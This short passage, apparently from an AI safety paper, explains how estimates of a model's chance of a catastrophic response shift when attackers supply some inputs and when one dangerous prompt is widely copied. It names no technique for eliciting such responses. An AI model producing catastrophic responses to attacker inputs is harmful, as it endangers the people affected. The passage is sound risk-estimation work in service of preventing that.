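The estimated chance of a catastrophic response must also reflect the inputs people really use. If 1% of real inputs come from attackers, and those inputs are 1,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophic response as the inputs in D, the true average is about 11 times the estimate. The inputs may not be independent either. If someone posts a dangerous prompt online and a million people copy it, they are mostly repeating one failure, so multiplying the average chance by the number of inputs would greatly exaggerate the chance of at least one catastrophe.
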